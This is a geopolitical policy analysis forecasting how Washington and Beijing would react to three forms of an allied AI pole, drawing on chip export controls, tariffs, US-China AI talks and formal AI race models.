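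Nvidia would have the same reason to complain if Washington blocked chip sales to an allied pole, which makes a ban less likely. American model developers would have the opposite interest if the pole took their customers, so trade complaints are more likely. American companies could also absorb the pole's firms without any government offer, as AMD did when it bought Silo. Brookings notes that Mistral increasingly relies on Microsoft for finance and customers. If Washington wanted to accelerate American AI development, it could probably do more by easing permits and safety rules than by adding money, because American companies already spend so much.

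A change of president can matter as much as anything an ally does. Johnson's government refused France computers, and Nixon's helped France with its missiles, although by then France had shown that it could build a bomb alone and had replaced de Gaulle with a friendlier president. The second Trump administration bargains country by country and readily threatens tariffs, which makes separate offers to a pole's members more likely. A successor more worried about the spread of dangerous models might threaten fewer tariffs but restrict more chips. If Leicht's four-year project started in 2027, it would have to deal with both administrations, because Trump's term ends in January 2029.

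## Expected reactions to three kinds of allied AI pole

An allied pole could take three forms: shared AI systems for hospitals, power grids and industry; an open-weight model, financed by the allies, that trails the leading American models by some months; or an attempt to match those models, with the allies deciding who may use the result. Washington and Beijing would probably react differently to each. The forecasts below assume that the project starts in 2027 with substantial funding and runs on American chips. Any odds are judgements based on a small number of past cases.

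| Project | Washington at first | Washington later | Beijing at first | Beijing later | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared systems for hospitals, grids and industry | Ignores it while Nvidia sells it chips | Threatens tariffs if members reserve contracts for one another | Complains of protectionism | Leaves its companies to compete on price; might delay materials | Fairly high for Washington, moderate for Beijing |
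| Open-weight model behind the frontier | Ignores it | Might restrict publication of a dangerous model | Welcomes it in words | Ignores it | Fairly high |
| Frontier project with restricted access | Makes separate offers to members | Delays chip licences, then bargains | Courts individual members | Retaliates if members cut off its supplies | Low |

### Hospitals, grids and industry

Brookings calls its proposal "modular sovereignty". The members would share what needs scale, such as large training runs, computing centres and testing, while each country kept control of its own applications. They would concentrate on systems where the buyer cares who operates them and under which country's law, such as those for hospitals, electricity grids, railways and ports. They would use foreign open-weight models where they could adapt them cheaply and securely. The first joint project could grow out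 of Noetra, the Japanese company building models for robots and factories.

This plan is less provocative than a frontier project but still expensive. Brookings estimates that it would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, because it includes energy, chips and installing the systems. That is in the same range as Leicht's $500 billion, and far more than governments have offered. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories, backed by at most €10 billion of public money.

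The proposal therefore relies on governments as customers. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. If they spent 1% of that on allied AI systems, suppliers would have €20 billion of orders a year, twice the public money in the gigafactory tender.

Those orders are also the part most likely to provoke a reaction from Washington. American companies are less established in factories than in offices, so few of them would lose existing customers at first. But Washington would be more likely to object to contracts that only a Japanese or German supplier can win. Brookings suggests using the security exceptions in world trade rules and choosing suppliers for security, performance and reciprocity instead of nationality alone. That might survive a legal challenge, but American officials have already called milder European purchasing rules protectionist.

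Brookings expects Washington to consider applying pressure through security relationships and imposing tariffs on chips and chipmaking equipment, besides conditions on chip licences and stricter terms for rented computing. Washington could impose the tariffs under Section 232, which lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds.

Chip licences would hurt this project less than they would hurt a frontier one. A hospital can keep running a useful system on two-year-old chips, so the stockpile that Brookings recommends would provide real protection. Cloud terms would matter more if the members rented from Amazon or Microsoft and could not move their work elsewhere. Security pressure is already visible in AI. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Washington deciding which NATO allies could use the American models best suited to cyber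 operations. The Section 232 tariffs would fall on Korean memory and Dutch machines that American data centres and chip plants need, so a tariff on some unrelated export seems more likely.

There is perhaps a four in five chance that Washington leaves such a project alone for its first year. If the members then reserve large contracts for one another, Washington is more likely than not to threaten tariffs within three years. An early sign would be a complaint in the US Trade Representative's annual report on foreign trade barriers about the purchasing rules.

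Beijing has more to lose from this design than from the other two. Chinese factories installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, and China's industry is already strong in the machines and software the allies would be building. Rules that kept Chinese controllers out of grids and ports would cost Chinese companies sales. Beijing would probably call the rules protectionist, as it did with the EU's technology package, and leave its companies to undercut the allies in other markets. Stronger retaliation is less likely, perhaps one chance in four, but China could delay export licences for the rare earth magnets that robot motors need. A sign of this would be robot makers in member countries waiting longer for magnets than their competitors elsewhere.

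### An open-weight model behind the frontier

A pooled open-weight model would compete mainly with free models, and many of the best of those are Chinese. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the best open-weight models have lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. An allied model a year behind the frontier would be eight months behind a model that anyone can download. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, the allied model could handle tasks less than a quarter as long as the downloadable model could.

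The allies might want the model anyway, to train their own engineers and to have a model whose development they had overseen. Washington would have little reason to object, because American companies could use the model too and it would take more users from Chinese developers than from American ones.

That could change if the model became good at breaking into computers, since nobody can recall published weights. The Commerce Department could then license chips only to buyers who agreed not to publish models above a certain capability. But a model a year behind would rarely be the first with a dangerous capability, and stopping the allies would achieve little if a Chinese company had already published something as dangerous. The chance that Washington tries to impose such a condition is perhaps one in ten. The first sign would be a draft export rule covering weights published by foreign developers.

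Beijing would find it hard to oppose an open model after promoting open-source AI for years, and Chinese developers could study and reuse the model. An invitation to bring the model into WAICO would be a sign that Beijing wanted more than free use.

### A project at the frontier

Reactions to the frontier project are the hardest to forecast, because no ally has yet had a frontier model that Washington could not switch off. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes how a government that expects AI to bring a decisive military advantage will guard its best systems from third countries. Such a government would presumably dislike an ally building an equivalent system that it could not guard.

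*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* adds that once AI has automated most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. Officials who believed this might ignore an allied project that started a year behind, since it would never catch up, or they might conclude that any rival is easiest to stop early. We therefore couldn't predict their reaction from this belief alone.

Washington would probably begin with separate offers, because they require little from it and the members differ in how much they need American protection. Japan, South Korea and Britain might receive guaranteed access to American models in return for staying out of the pole. A finance minister could justify accepting by citing *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026), which argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Washington is already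 trying to tie allies more closely to its own grouping, though *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (Euronews, 12 November 2026) reports that not everyone welcomed this. Three days later, ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration.

Offers of this kind are likely within a year of credible funding, with a probability of perhaps two in three. Deliberate delays to chip licences are less likely at the start, but the odds rise to about even if the allied models come within a few months of the frontier. A complete ban on chips seems very unlikely. After a delay, Washington would probably bargain over security standards and the list of permitted users, because the allies could make concessions on both and still keep their project. The first sign might be a large chip order that waits months for a licence without explanation, or an access agreement with one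 member that includes a clause on joint projects.

The allies' strength in that bargaining would depend partly on US rivalry with China. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that middle powers should use as leverage the fact that the United States needs their help to beat China. If the United States felt secure in its lead, or had settled its differences with China, it would need them less.

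Beijing would welcome an end to the American monopoly, but it would expect secrets to flow between the pole and Washington. It would probably court individual members, perhaps with research cooperation or secure supplies of materials. Such an offer to a single member would be the sign to look for. If the members also adopted new American export controls, China might well respond by requiring export licences for critical metals, as it did in 2023.

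### When a third competitor changes the American lead

After the November summit with China, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A simple calculation shows when an allied pole would shorten that lead. The lead over the nearest rival is the smaller of two gaps:

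American lead = min(China's gap, the pole's gap)

How far China trails the US in AI is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a gap of up to nine months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) instead reports a performance difference of about 3%, which does not translate into months. The figures below are illustrative. The last column shows the case in which leaks of technology or computing power from the pole save China two months.

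| China behind | Pole behind | Lead without the pole | Lead with the pole | Lead over China after leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 months | 12 months | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| 9 months | 12 months | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| 14 months | 12 months | 14 | 12 | 12 |
| 9 months | 6 months | 9 | 6 | 7 |

In the first three rows, the pole does not change the lead, because China is already closer. The pole shortens the lead only if it overtakes China, as in the last two rows, and even then Washington might not mind an ally in second place. Leakage is worse for the United States because it reduces the lead over China in every row, even where the pole is far behind.

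A pole that trails China has few model secrets worth stealing, so two months is probably too high for such a pole. Its chips would still be useful to Chinese customers. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to restrict their use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, where they can rent chips they cannot buy. An allied pole could meet much of Washington's concern by checking who rents its machines, which would be a much smaller concession than giving up the project.

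A difference of a month or two doesn't mean much. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that developers release models at intervals, so the measured gap depends on which American and Chinese models are compared, or on how the curve between releases is smoothed.

### The same question in a race model

A government might respond to a rival by taking less care instead of spending more. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity.

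Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the best is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is then roughly its expected payoff. If it stays behind, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). It will overtake when

*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > Δ/*e*

So the leader cannot choose a safety level above Δ/*e* without giving the second team a reason to try to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the limit is 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster.

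A pole in third place does not change Δ, so the leader takes the same precautions as before, which agrees with the calculation in months. But Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams raise the danger when capabilities are public, because a newcomer may be first or second. With μ and *e* both at 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 75% with three.

The model gives every team the same enmity, which doesn't fit an American ally well. If enmities differ, the leader is limited by the lowest value of Δ/*e* among its rivals. Suppose China is 0.3 behind with enmity 0.6, and the pole is 0.2 behind with enmity 0.2. China's limit is 0.5 and the pole's is 1, so a friendly pole in second place doesn't lower the leader's limit. But if leakage then cuts China's distance to 0.2, the limit falls to 0.33. On these assumptions, Washington should worry more about the pole's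 security than about its performance.

The model also has a single winner, and no team can tax, buy or obstruct another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a more recent version in which companies choose how much computing power to spend on research. In its illustrative case, three rival laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common speed limit, they would take 69 months. Under Gan's main assumptions, each laboratory races harder when there are more of them. But the laboratories are evenly matched, so this result applies better to an allied pole at the frontier than to one behind it.

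Gan also finds that if every laboratory published its discoveries at once, they would all slow down, because none could get ahead. An allied open-weight model would not have this effect, because it would come from one developer and the leaders would still keep their findings private.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied pairs of people who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Fear of falling behind, the opponent's behaviour and early momentum all pushed them towards unsafe choices. The behaviour of laboratory volunteers is weak evidence of how governments would act, but the result fits the expectation that a competitor matters most when it threatens to catch up.

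### Whether either power could go faster

One objection is that both powers are already racing as fast as they can. Brookings expects five American companies to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure. It also cites estimates that private AI investment in 2025 was about $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure leaves out much state money. The Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes both countries as still racing while voicing concern about the dangers.

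Local opposition and finance are the main constraints on the American companies. García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, reports that about two-thirds of Americans oppose building data centres, and that opponents blocked or delayed some 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The largest companies had issued more than $350 billion in bonds by September. China is short of advanced chips. An allied laboratory in Toronto or Paris would not ease any of these constraints.

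The objection is largely right about money, but governments can still change the pace by other means. A president could use a foreign competitor to argue for faster permits, much as DARPA used Japan in 1983. Officials can also hold back a model or allow its release, as they did in June. Companies could also move computing power from customers to research, since the racing laboratories in Gan's illustrative case use only half of theirs for research.

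Politics could also slow AI down. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) describes how fear of catastrophe put AI at the top of the September summit's agenda. If either government seriously considered a pause, opponents could point to an allied project as one more competitor that would not stop. Americans can already make that argument more strongly about China, so the pole would add little. The chance of a clear case of acceleration is perhaps one in ten for the frontier project and lower for the others.

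### The "super intelligence" talks

Washington and Beijing have begun to negotiate about AI without the allies. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported no major breakthrough.

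Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) adds in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. Washington was tightening its chip restrictions that week. Another meeting should follow at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

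None of this limits how fast either country develops AI, and García Herrero concludes that Europe is not part of the conversation. The two powers would have little reason to invite a pole that ran hospital systems or published an older model to join it. They might still agree on testing standards that the pole's members would later have to accept to sell abroad.

A frontier project would be harder to leave out. A channel for reporting incidents is incomplete if it excludes a third laboratory that could cause one, and a limit on dangerous models works poorly if the allies can ignore it. Washington would still probably talk to the allies separately and speak for them in talks with Beijing. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere and invited others to sign. France, which had not helped write the treaty, refused and kept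 testing above ground until 1974. An allied pole could refuse in the same way only if it did not need American chips for its next model. An invitation to send even an observer to the Dialogue would be a strong sign that both powers expected the project to last.

### How speed and cheap models change the forecasts

The likely reactions also depend on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) distinguishes four scenarios by the speed of progress and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives.

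| Scenario | Progress | Gap to cheap models | Likely change in the reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Washington rations its best models and may obstruct a frontier project early |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Washington offers graded access to draw members away, but the project has time to catch up and bargain |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Losing American models hurts less, and free Chinese models make a pooled one hard to justify |
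| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Governments argue mostly about contracts and subsidies, as they did over Airbus |

Progress is currently fast, and the four-month lag of open-weight models suggests a fairly small gap. These conditions are closest to Transform or Die, although Winter-Levy sees the beginnings of a Chokepoint World in the June restrictions.

If Chinese developers fall further behind, as Ahmed reports they may, the best free models will probably fall behind too. The allies would then have a stronger reason to build their own frontier model, and Washington would have more to protect by delaying chip shipments to them. The probability of such a delay would rise well above 50%. Winter-Levy recommends that middle powers acquire leverage at supply chain chokepoints in almost any scenario, and that leverage would be most valuable in this one.
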